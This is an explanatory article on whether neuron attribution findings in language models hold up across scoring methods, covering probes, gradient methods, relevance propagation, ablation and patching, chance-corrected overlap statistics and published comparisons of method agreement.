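# Robustness of Neuron Attribution Findings to the Choice of Attribution Method

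## What is a neuron attribution finding, and when is it robust?

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple units called neurons, and predicts the next piece of text. Neuron attribution scores those neurons by how much each one matters to something the model does, such as adding numbers, writing French or refusing a harmful request. A neuron attribution finding is any conclusion researchers draw from the scores, such as which neurons handle French, how many there are, or whether models with more of them write better French. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) points out that importance scores are now also used in practical work, including pruning (deleting parts of a model to make it cheaper to run) and edits meant to make a model safer.

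Researchers can compute the score in many ways, and they have no list of truly important neurons to check the result against. This raises the question of whether a finding depends on the method used. A finding is robust to the choice of attribution method if it stays about the same when researchers change only the scoring procedure.

### The feed-forward block and its neurons

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*,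 write the feed-forward block, without its bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the incoming vector, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The same formula, taken apart into single neurons, reads

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, with aᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

Neuron i is one term of this sum. Its key kᵢ (row i of K) determines which inputs activate it, its activation aᵢ is a number measuring how strongly they do so, and its value vᵢ (row i of V) is the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by aᵢ. The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The model Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 65,536 in all, the total used in the arithmetic below.

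Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use a gated version of the block. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes each neuron in this version as having two input vectors instead of one, with an activation that is the product of a gate term and a linear term. The neuron is still one hidden unit with a single activation, but that activation can now be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it. A neuron that swings between large positive and large negative values will rank near the bottom when neurons are scored by average activation, because its average is near zero, and near the top when they are scored by average absolute activation.

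Some studies use the word "neuron" for something other than a hidden unit. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, rank the 768 output dimensions of each layer of models such as BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain why hidden units and output dimensions are not interchangeable. The non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which gives individual hidden units a special status that output dimensions lack. Roughly speaking, one could rotate the axes of the output space and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model computes.

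Eswar and colleagues use another unit, the row of a weight matrix, including the matrices of the attention block. Some of these rows correspond to hidden units, because zeroing a row of either input matrix in a gated block silences exactly one hidden unit. A row of the gated block's output matrix corresponds to an output dimension. Two studies that both report "the top 1% of neurons" may therefore be counting different units.

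### From scores to a conclusion

In most studies, researchers pick a behaviour and a set of inputs that brings it out, score every neuron on each input, average the scores over the inputs, keep the top-k set (the k neurons with the highest averages), and draw a conclusion from that set. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the alternative of keeping every neuron whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

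Arora and colleagues' experiments on subject–verb agreement illustrate the chain. The inputs are 300 pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is". The behaviour is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two verb forms. An attribution method estimates how much each neuron contributes to that gap, and the researchers select the k neurons with the highest average estimates. They then test this set on 40 further pairs by fixing all other neurons at their average activations.

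Some seemingly minor choices affect the result. Eswar and colleagues pool all rows of a model into a single ranking, whereas *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes the top five neurons of every layer. A quota per layer spreads the selected neurons evenly over the layers by construction, so the raw selection cannot show that a behaviour is located in the middle of the network.

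The chain also rests on an assumption that *Perturbation Probing* (2026) makes explicit. Giving each neuron its own score presupposes that its importance does not depend on what happens to the others. If two neurons do the same job and either would suffice, removing one changes nothing. A method that removes neurons one at a time therefore gives both a score near zero, while a method that looks at activation strength may put both at the top.

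### Three kinds of claim

What a change of method can do to a finding depends on what the finding asserts. The examples in this part are invented.

An identity claim names particular neurons as the important ones: "These fifty neurons, among them neuron 1,204 of layer 11, handle subject-verb agreement in this model." A pattern claim describes how importance is distributed over the network, regardless of which specific neurons are important: "The agreement neurons lie mostly in the middle third of the layers." Pattern claims also include claims about how many neurons are important or how many of them two tasks share. A capability correlation relates a measure of neurons to performance across models, training checkpoints, languages or tasks: "Across twelve models, the more neurons English and Swahili share, the better the model answers questions in Swahili."

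A pattern claim can hold across methods even when the identity claim does not. If the middle layers contain several hundred neurons that do nearly the same work, two methods may each pick fifty of them with little overlap, and both lists will still point to the middle layers. Statisticians face the same situation when choosing predictive variables, and *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) discusses measures that rate two selections as more alike when the variables that differ between them are highly similar.

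The reverse can also happen, though people are less likely to expect it. Suppose method A selects fifty neurons for English and fifty for Swahili, with five neurons in both sets. Method B keeps forty neurons from each set, including the shared five, and fills the remaining ten places in both sets with the same ten neurons, which are active on almost any text. Four fifths of each set is unchanged, so the identity claim holds up fairly well. But the number of shared neurons has risen from five to fifteen, and any theory of multilingual processing based on that number would have to be revised.

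Capability correlations depend only on differences between models, so they can hold or fail independently of the other claims. If method B finds twice as many neurons as method A in every model, the claim about how many neurons there are fails, but the correlation is unchanged. Now suppose that the twelve models share between 18% and 24% of their neurons across the two languages. If a new method shifts each figure randomly up or down by up to three points, the pattern claim "about a fifth" still holds, but the order of the models could change enough to remove the correlation.

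If two methods return identical sets of neurons for every task and every model, then every count or overlap computed from those sets is also identical. Otherwise, each claim needs to be checked separately.

### Measuring agreement, and what chance alone produces

The usual measure of agreement between two top-k sets is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

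J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard overlap runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). It is lower than most readers expect because every neuron that appears in only one set adds to the denominator. When both sets have k neurons and share a fraction s of them, the union contains 2k − sk neurons, so J = s/(2 − s) and s = 2J/(1 + J). A Jaccard overlap of 0.16 therefore means that the two sets share 0.32/1.16, or about 28%, of their members. With sets of 100, that is 28 neurons in common out of 172 distinct ones.

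Whether 28% is a lot depends on the chance overlap, the overlap expected between two randomly drawn sets of the same sizes. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* derives it for sets of equal size. If set A contains k of the N neurons, each neuron in a randomly drawn set B of k neurons has a probability of k/N of being in A, so the two sets share k²/N neurons on average. For sets of different sizes, the product of the two sizes replaces k².

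The chance value of the Jaccard overlap follows directly. If each set holds a fraction p of all neurons, they share a fraction p² of the network by chance and together cover 2p − p². Dividing one by the other gives p/(2 − p). Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove the general formula for the case where every item enters each set independently with a fixed probability. For sets of fixed size it is a very close approximation. In a model with 65,536 neurons the numbers are these:

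| Share of neurons selected | Neurons in each set | Shared by chance | Jaccard overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 655 | 6.5 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 6,554 | 655 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 19,661 | 5,898 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 32,768 | 16,384 | 0.33 |

So a Jaccard overlap of 0.16 is about thirty times the chance value if the sets are the top 1%, but slightly below chance if they are the top 30%. Readers can't interpret the overlap without knowing the set size. The formula closely matches a result from Fan and colleagues, who included a random ranking among their methods. For their sets of 10, 30 and 50 out of 768 units, it predicts an average Jaccard overlap of 0.020, and they measured 0.021.

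Kuncheva proposes an index that corrects for chance overlap. It divides the observed overlap minus the chance overlap by the largest possible overlap minus the chance overlap, which is (s − p)/(1 − p) in the notation used here. The index equals 1 for identical sets and is close to 0 for random ones, whatever their size. The 28% agreement above scores 0.27 for top-1% sets and −0.03 for top-30% sets.

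Even this correction can overstate the agreement between two methods, because it treats every neuron as equally likely to be chosen. In an extreme case, each method picks its 655 neurons at random from the same layer of 4,096. The two sets will share about 105 neurons instead of 6.5, and their Jaccard overlap will be almost 0.09, although the methods agree only on the layer. A stricter baseline draws random sets with the same number of neurons per layer as the real ones. Eswar and colleagues use such layer-matched controls to test how removing the selected rows affects a model, and the same logic applies to overlaps.

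Rank correlation compares complete orderings instead of top sets. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two lists of ranks. Kendall's version is the number of neuron pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both equal 1 for identical orderings and average 0 for unrelated ones. With more than two methods, one can average the correlation over all pairs of methods, as *EEG-Xplain* (2026) does for scores of the input channels in models of brain recordings. Fan and colleagues note that these measures do not apply directly to two top-k lists, since the lists contain different neurons.

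Rank correlation and top-k overlap can disagree almost completely when computed over the whole network. Suppose two methods order all 65,536 neurons identically, except that the second method swaps the first method's top 655 neurons with the next 655. Spearman's correlation is then 0.99999, but the Jaccard overlap of the top-1% sets is 0. If the methods instead agree exactly on which neurons make up the top 1% and order the rest at random, the Jaccard overlap is 1 and the correlation is about 0.03. Top-k overlap is the relevant measure for an identity claim about a small set of neurons.

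### Method, data, seed, threshold, model

Two lists of neurons can differ for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, calls a result robust when different analyses of the same data give a similar answer, and replicable when the same analysis gives a similar answer on different data. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) calls a variable selection procedure stable when it keeps choosing the same variables even if the data sample or the procedure's own randomness changes.

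Changes of data and changes of method are easy to confuse because the same statistics are used to measure the effects of both. Eswar and colleagues report Jaccard overlaps between a method's selection from 8 text samples and the same method's selection from 128, and separately between the selections of different methods. Only the overlaps between different methods are evidence about robustness to the choice of method. *Perturbation Probing* compares neuron sets from three ways of altering the prompt while keeping the scoring rule fixed, so it also tests a change of data. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* is a good template for testing a change of method because it varies only the scoring formula and keeps the prompts, the number of neurons selected per layer (five) and the subsequent tests the same.

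Random seeds matter mainly for methods that involve training or sampling, such as probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a property from neuron activations. If training a probe twice on the same data yields two lists that share 60% of their neurons, then 60% agreement between the probe and another method is not evidence that the methods conflict. The threshold also matters, because moving from the top 1% of neurons to the top 30% changes both the observed overlap and the overlap expected by chance. Comparing results from two studies that used different thresholds therefore mixes the effect of the threshold with any difference in agreement between methods.

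Changing the model is the most drastic of these changes. Neuron 1,204 of layer 11 in one model need not correspond to the neuron with the same number in a separately trained model, because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. Identity claims therefore do not carry over between models without a procedure for matching neurons, but pattern claims do. Capability correlations across models need a number that can be compared between them, such as a count or an overlap. The attribution method is used to compute that number for every model in the sample, so the choice of method can affect the correlation.

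## How do the main methods score a neuron?

Activation statistics and probes measure how closely a neuron's activation follows a concept in the text, such as whether a word names a country. They require text labelled for the concept and don't use the model's output. Gradient methods, relevance propagation, ablation and patching measure how much the output depends on the neuron. They require a number m that summarises the behaviour, such as the difference between the model's raw scores for "are" and "is". In the formulas below, a is the neuron's activation and a(x) is its activation on input x.

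### Activation statistics

The simplest score compares two averages:

score = (average a on words with the concept) − (average a on all other words)

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) introduced this score as "Probeless", because it involves no probe. Probeless takes the absolute value of the difference. For a property with more than two values, such as grammatical case, it adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of values. Fan and colleagues keep the sign, so a neuron that is active on everything except country names ranks near the top for that property with Probeless but near the bottom with their version. Either version takes one forward pass (a single run of the model) over the labelled text, plus averaging and sorting.

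Mean difference does not adjust for the scale of each neuron's activations, so a neuron that moves between 0 and 10 outranks one that moves between 0 and 1, even if both follow the concept perfectly.

Intersection over union, which Fan and colleagues borrow from research on image models, avoids this problem. It sets a threshold for each neuron at a fixed percentile of its activations and then treats the neuron as simply on or off:

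score = (words where the neuron is on and the concept is present) / (words where at least one of the two holds)

This score is the Jaccard overlap applied to sets of words instead of sets of neurons. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten leaves the score unchanged, but the score depends on the percentile used to set the threshold. If the threshold leaves every neuron on for 5% of words and the concept covers 1%, no neuron can score above 0.2.

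A third statistic is the neuron's mean activation on a task's inputs, without any comparison text. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) objects that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the score can't show whether the neuron pushes the output up or down. A neuron that is active on almost any text will also rank high for every task. LAPE, a score for language-specific neurons, is a similar statistic that compares how often a neuron is active in different languages.

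### Probes

A linear probe predicts the concept from all neurons together. It multiplies each activation by a weight θₙ, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θₙ| + λ₂ Σθₙ²

and the score of neuron n is |θₙ|. The logarithms penalise wrong predictions, and the terms with λ₁ and λ₂ penalise large weights. A probe with only the λ₁ term has an L1 penalty (also called lasso), a probe with only the λ₂ term has an L2 penalty (ridge), and a probe with both is an elastic net.

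L1 and L2 penalties produce different lists of neurons. Under L1, the probe puts its weight on whichever neuron gives the most signal per unit of weight, and most other weights end up at exactly zero. Under L2, the penalty for two weights of 0.5 is half the penalty for one weight of 1, so the probe spreads its weight over neurons that carry the same information. Fan and colleagues recommend L1 for finding a few specialised neurons and L2 for finding groups that jointly represent a concept. The penalty therefore builds in an assumption about how the model stores the concept, so a short list from an L1 probe is not evidence that the model stores it in few neurons.

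The Gaussian probe assumes that activations follow a normal distribution for each value of the concept, and fits one joint distribution over all neurons. It then picks the neuron that best predicts the concept on its own, then the neuron that adds most to the first, and so on. A neuron's score is its place in this order. The probe needs only one round of training, but a full ranking of 768 units takes 768 + 767 + … + 1 = 295,296 comparisons. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this greedy search can miss the best set, because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. The probe also fits poorly where activations are far from normally distributed.

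A linear probe needs a forward pass over the text and a training run for every concept, with more runs to choose λ₁ and λ₂. The weight it assigns to a neuron also depends on which other neurons are in the data, so leaving one out can change the weights of all the others. A neuron's mean difference is computed from that neuron alone and does not change when others are left out.

Researchers who score neurons with probes or activation statistics assume that the model uses the information its neurons encode. Antverg and Belinkov call this assumption a pitfall and distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses.

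### Gradient methods

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the output measure changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. One backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, yields this number for every neuron. The simplest gradient score multiplies it by the activation:

gradient times activation = a · ∂m/∂a

If m changes linearly with a, gradient times activation is exactly what the neuron contributes compared with an activation of zero. Otherwise, the score can be far too low or far too high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers an output that levels off as its input grows, which matches the formula 1 − e^(−5a). Raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at a = 1, so the score is only 0.034. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the score can also be too high. If the next unit computes max(a − 1, 0) and a is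 1.1, the output is 0.1 but the score is 1.1.

Attribution patching estimates what would happen if the neuron took its activation from another prompt x′:

attribution patching = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken on x

Gradient times activation uses the same formula with zero in place of a(x′) and the sign flipped. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that attribution patching can score all neurons with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It also describes two situations in which important neurons get scores near zero. The neuron can be on a flat stretch of the curve, as in the example above, or its direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the true total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect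 by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in attribution patching in general. When one neuron changes by δ, the largest part of the error is usually ½ · δ² · m″(a), where m″ measures how sharply the output curve bends. They find that most of the bending comes from the rest of the network rather than the neuron's own activation function, so one can't tell from a neuron alone whether its score is reliable. Their method for computing the missing term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass.

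Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient along a path from a reference value a₀ to the actual value:

integrated gradients = (a − a₀) · (average of ∂m/∂a along the path from a₀ to a)

For the curve that levels off, this gives the correct 0.993. In practice, the average is taken over a few points on the path, and each point needs a backward pass. Arora and colleagues use ten points, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses five.

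The path can run through the neurons or through the input. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, moves the model's input gradually from a reference input to the actual one and adds up, over small steps,

conductance = Σ (∂m/∂a at this step) · (change in a during this step)

Their original formula sums over all input variables and was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it reduces to the form shown here, which is integrated gradients along the path that the layer's activations take as the input changes. In a simple layered network, the scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every feed-forward block, so the neuron scores in one block add up only to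 the change that passes through that block.

Li and Subramani use another variant, which also moves the input but multiplies the neuron's total change by the plain average of the gradients. If a neuron switches on only near the end of the path, conductance counts only the gradients from that stretch, whereas this variant counts gradients from the whole path equally. Two studies that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore have computed different scores.

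*Perturbation Probing* avoids gradients altogether. Its score is

(d · vₙ) · (a(x′) − a(x))

where vₙ is the neuron's value vector and d is the direction that separates two sets of output words, such as typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. The score takes two forward passes per prompt and no backward pass. It assumes that the neuron acts on the output directly. As Kramár and colleagues note about direct effects in general, such a measure can't find neurons that matter only through what later components do with their output.

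### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the value of m and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share on to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the rules aim to keep the total constant from layer to layer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the result as a · ρ, where ρ is a modified gradient. Their own method, RelP, inserts ρ into the formula for attribution patching:

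RelP = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ρ

The modifications apply to the non-linear parts of the network. At an activation function, ρ uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, because the ratio is not zero where the function is flat. Where the model multiplies two numbers, as in a gated block, ρ uses half the gradient. For example, if the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12, which is double their product. Using half the gradient gives 3 twice, for the correct total of 6. ρ also treats the attention weights as constants, along with the scaling factor in the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream.

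RelP takes as much compute as attribution patching. Its scores depend on which LRP rules are used, and LRP offers several for some components. For linear steps, one rule is the same as gradient times input, and another gives more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which words a later attention block attends to.

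### Ablation and patching

The most direct method is to change the neuron and run the model again:

effect = m(x, with the neuron's activation set to a*) − m(x)

Zero ablation sets a* to 0, mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a set of texts, and activation patching sets it to the neuron's activation on another prompt. Li and Subramani point out that zero has no special meaning for the model, which is why many researchers prefer the alternatives.

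This formula is exact, but it needs a separate forward pass for every neuron and prompt. For 65,536 neurons and 300 prompts, that is almost 20 million passes. Testing each neuron separately at every position in the text takes even more. Kramár and colleagues calculate 2.7 billion neuron positions for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In practice, researchers often use a gradient method to shortlist neurons and patch only those. Patching then removes neurons that the gradient method overrated, but it can't recover neurons that the gradient method missed.

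Patching works in two directions. Noising tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour by taking its activation from a prompt where the behaviour doesn't occur and inserting it into a run on a prompt where it does. Denoising does the reverse, to test whether the neuron is sufficient.

A neuron's score also depends on whether researchers take the absolute value before or after averaging over prompts. A neuron that raises the output by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 1 if they take the absolute value first and 0 if they average first. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value first for attribution patching, so that opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel out.

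### Three neurons, scored by every method

A small invented network shows how far the methods can diverge. A concept c is 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. Neuron A has activation 10c and no effect on the output. Neurons B and C each have activation c, and the output is min(B + C, 1), so it rises with B + C up to 1 and then stays flat. The output therefore always equals c, and either B or C alone would be enough to produce it.

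| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean activation | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 probe | all the weight | 0 | 0 |
| L2 probe (relative weights) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation at c = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, from c = 0 into c = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, from c = 1 into c = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
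| Integrated gradients or conductance, from zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RelP with ρ taken at c = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RelP with ρ taken at c = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation of one neuron at c = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching one neuron, from c = 0 into c = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching one neuron, from c = 1 into c = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out signs. Ablating B and C together at c = 1 changes the output by 1, although ablating either one alone does not change it.

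The L1 penalty leads the probe to use A alone, because raising the prediction by a given amount takes only a tenth as much weight on A as on B. The L2 penalty is lowest for the same prediction when the weights are in proportion to the activations, 10:1:1. Depending on λ₁ and λ₂, an elastic net gives A either all the weight or more than ten times as much as B. Scale has little effect on the Gaussian probe. If each neuron has a little noise, without which the probe couldn't fit the distribution, any of the three could come first, and the other two would then add almost nothing.

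At c = 1, B + C equals 2, which is on the flat part of the curve, so the gradient is zero and so is every score that multiplies by it. Integrated gradients moves B and C together from 0 to 1. Their sum reaches 1 halfway, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and averages 0.5. If the path started at the same place but used only the five points in Li and Subramani's formula (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), three would lie before the halfway mark and the score would be 0.6. RelP uses the ratio of output to input, 1/2, and gives 0.5 without a path.

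The result for integrated gradients also depends on B and C moving together. If B moves from 0 to 1 while C stays at 1, the sum never falls below 1, so the gradient is zero throughout and B scores 0. Averaging the gradient over the whole path of a single neuron and multiplying by the distance always gives the exact effect of patching that neuron alone.

### Why the scores disagree

Neuron A carries information that the network doesn't use. All the methods based on labels rank it first or level with the neurons that produce the output, and all the methods based on the output give it a score of zero. More data would not reduce this disagreement, because the two groups of methods correctly measure different things.

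A leads B in mean difference only because its activations are on a larger scale, so dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation would remove the lead. In a real model the size of an activation is partly arbitrary, because a neuron contributes its activation multiplied by its value vector. In a block with ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its value vector by ten would leave the block's output unchanged. The neuron's mean difference would be ten times as large, but its gradient times activation would stay the same, because the gradient would be ten times smaller.

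After such rescaling, the three neurons would be identical in the data. An L2 probe would give them equal weights. For an L1 probe, the penalty would be the same however a given total weight was divided among them, so the division would depend on noise or on details of the training software. Real neurons are rarely perfect copies, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever several of them follow a concept closely, so a neuron can be missing from an L1 probe's list just because a similar neuron is on it.

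Redundancy concerns the output rather than the data. B and C form an OR gate, meaning either is enough to produce the output, so noising finds neither and denoising finds both. The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that AND gates behave the opposite way. If the output were max(B + C − 1, 0), so that both neurons had to be active, removing either would eliminate the output and inserting either into a c = 0 run would have no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising can't recover a complete OR gate and denoising can't recover a complete AND gate. A study that patches in only one direction will therefore systematically miss neurons in one type of gate.

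Saturation, the flat part of the curve, is easy to confuse with redundancy because both produce zero scores in the example. A model with a single neuron D and output min(2D, 1), a variation on an example by Dhamdhere and colleagues, shows the difference. At D = 1 the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation gives D a score of zero. Ablating D lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ablation gives it a nonzero score, as does integrated gradients. Approximating the effect of ablation more accurately therefore helps with saturation but not with redundancy, where the exact effect of changing one neuron is zero.

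The last cause is the reference, the value that stands for "this neuron is not contributing". With zero as the reference, ablating B and C together at c = 1 lowers the output by 1. With the mean as the reference, both go to 0.5, so their sum is still 1 and the output doesn't change. Integrated gradients from the mean also gives both neurons a score of 0. If only a fifth of the reference texts had c = 1, both means would be 0.2, and mean ablation of the pair would lower the output by 0.6. Two researchers can therefore apply the same method to the same model and get different results because the concept is more common in one researcher's texts.

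### Do single-neuron effects add up?

Single-neuron scores rely on effects being additive, meaning that the effect of changing several neurons together equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone. In the example, this sum can be smaller or larger than the joint effect. At c = 1, the single effects of B and C add up to 0, but the joint effect is 1. When we insert their values from the c = 1 run into the c = 0 run, the single effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is again 1.

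Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores for B and C add up to 1, but they imply that removing B alone would lower the output by 0.5, when in fact it changes nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues note that their own scores likewise match the effect of ablating all neurons of a layer but not of ablating only some of them. One could measure the interactions directly, but 65,536 neurons form more than two billion pairs. Zhang and Wang therefore leave the interaction terms out of their correction and argue that these affect totals for groups of neurons but not the ranking of single neurons. That is true if the ranking is meant to order neurons by their individual effects, but such a ranking is of little help in finding B and C.

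Changing random groups of neurons captures some of the interaction between them. Kramár and colleagues' subsampling method patches each neuron with probability p, then compares the average effect of groups that contain a given neuron with that of groups that don't. In the example, noising a group at c = 1 has an effect only if the group contains both B and C, so each gets a score of p. Subsampling therefore agrees with integrated gradients at p = 0.5 and nearly agrees with single ablation at p = 0.01. Kramár and colleagues treat the dependence on p as a small bias, but it accounts for the entire score of each neuron in a redundant pair.

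*Perturbation Probing* contains a direct test of additivity. For each pair of neurons i and j, the violation is

ε = |effect of both − effect of i − effect of j| / |effect of both|

where 0 means perfect additivity. B and C at c = 1 would score 1. The test covers the 15 highest-ranked neurons, which form 105 pairs, in each of four models. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, the average violation was 0.022. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise, and the test was uninformative.

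The low average for Qwen3-4B is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems, because it includes only pairs in which at least one neuron had a measurable effect of its own. This excludes redundant pairs like B and C, in which neither neuron has a measurable effect alone, and those pairs violate additivity most. All the neurons also came from the top of one method's ranking. The result shows that a few strong neurons in one model act almost independently, which is useful for anyone who wants to edit those neurons.

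The paper also argues that additivity is exact within a layer, because removing one neuron doesn't change the input of its neighbours. The inputs do stay the same, but that doesn't make additivity exact. B and C could be in the same layer and still interact when a later step computes min(B + C, 1). The violation of 0.064 within layers of Llama-3.1-8B is small, but exact additivity would require zero.

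In Qwen3.5-2B, two neurons from different layers work together when the model corrects a false statement in the prompt. In a test of 16 prompts, ablating one neuron stopped the model from correcting the statement on one prompt, ablating the other stopped it on two, and ablating both stopped it on five.

For larger groups, *Perturbation Probing* compares the measured effect of ablation with the sum of the neurons' direct contributions. In Qwen3-4B the two differed by about 4% for the top 50 neurons and 9% for the top 1,000. In Llama-3.2-3B the measured effect exceeded the sum by 11% for 50 neurons, 22% for 200 and 37% for 1,000. Part of this gap may come from indirect effects through later layers, which the sum omits even for a single neuron, rather than from interaction between neurons. Whatever the cause, adding up scores in Llama-3.2-3B understates a group's effect, and more so for larger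 groups.

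## How far do different methods select the same neurons?

When two methods each pick a short list of neurons in a real model, the lists usually share fewer than half of their neurons, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Published overlaps between pairs of methods range from about 16% to about 80%, and part of that range comes from how researchers set up the comparison rather than from the scoring formulas.

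### Six methods for linguistic concepts

Fan and colleagues carried out the first broad comparison in 2023. They tested six methods that score neurons against labelled concepts: Probeless, intersection over union, the Gaussian probe, and linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net). They used three similar 12-layer models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Each method ranked the 768 output dimensions of a layer for each of 33 concepts, and the researchers kept the top 10, 30 and 50. The concepts were 20 parts of speech (such as plural nouns), three semantic tags (such as present tense) and ten labels that mark where a phrase begins or continues.

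Researchers had usually tested a list of selected neurons by training a classifier on those neurons alone and checking how well it predicted the concept. Fan and colleagues show that this is weak evidence, because randomly chosen neurons also do well. With 30 random neurons from BERT, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the best method. With 100 neurons, the figures were 92% and 98%. The team therefore measured agreement between methods, on the hypothesis that neurons selected by several methods carry more information than the rest.

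AvgOverlap and NeuronVote both measure how closely a method's selection of neurons matches those of other methods. AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard overlap between a method's list and each of the other methods' lists. NeuronVote first merges the lists into one ranking, in which a neuron earns more points the higher each method ranks it, as in a Borda count election. A method's score is the Jaccard overlap between its list and the top of the merged ranking.

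On parts of speech in BERT, AvgOverlap ranged from 0.086 for the Gaussian probe to 0.269 for Probeless, and NeuronVote ranged from 0.169 to 0.532 for the same two methods. A random ranking scored 0.021 on both. NeuronVote is higher because a single method that ranks neurons differently has little effect on the pooled ranking but lowers every other method's AvgOverlap. A NeuronVote of 0.532 means that Probeless shares about 69% of its neurons with the pooled list; it does not measure overlap with any individual method.

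### Where "over 60%" comes from

The abstract reports that the methods share over 60% of their rankings when they identify the most important neurons, while the average overlaps are at most 0.27. The figures differ because they refer to different methods. The 60% holds for only two of the fifteen pairs: Probeless and the elastic net, at 66%, and the elastic net and the L1 probe, at up to 64%. Probeless and the L1 probe come third at 55%. The L2 probe reaches at most 29% with any other method.

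An appendix gives NeuronVote scores with a single method as the only voter. In that case the pooled ranking is just that method's list, so the score is an ordinary Jaccard overlap between two methods:

| | Elastic net | L1 probe | L2 probe | Intersection over union | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.110 |
| Elastic net | | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.216 | 0.096 |
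| L1 probe | | | 0.237 | 0.195 | 0.092 |
| L2 probe | | | | 0.160 | not given |
| Intersection over union | | | | | 0.085 |

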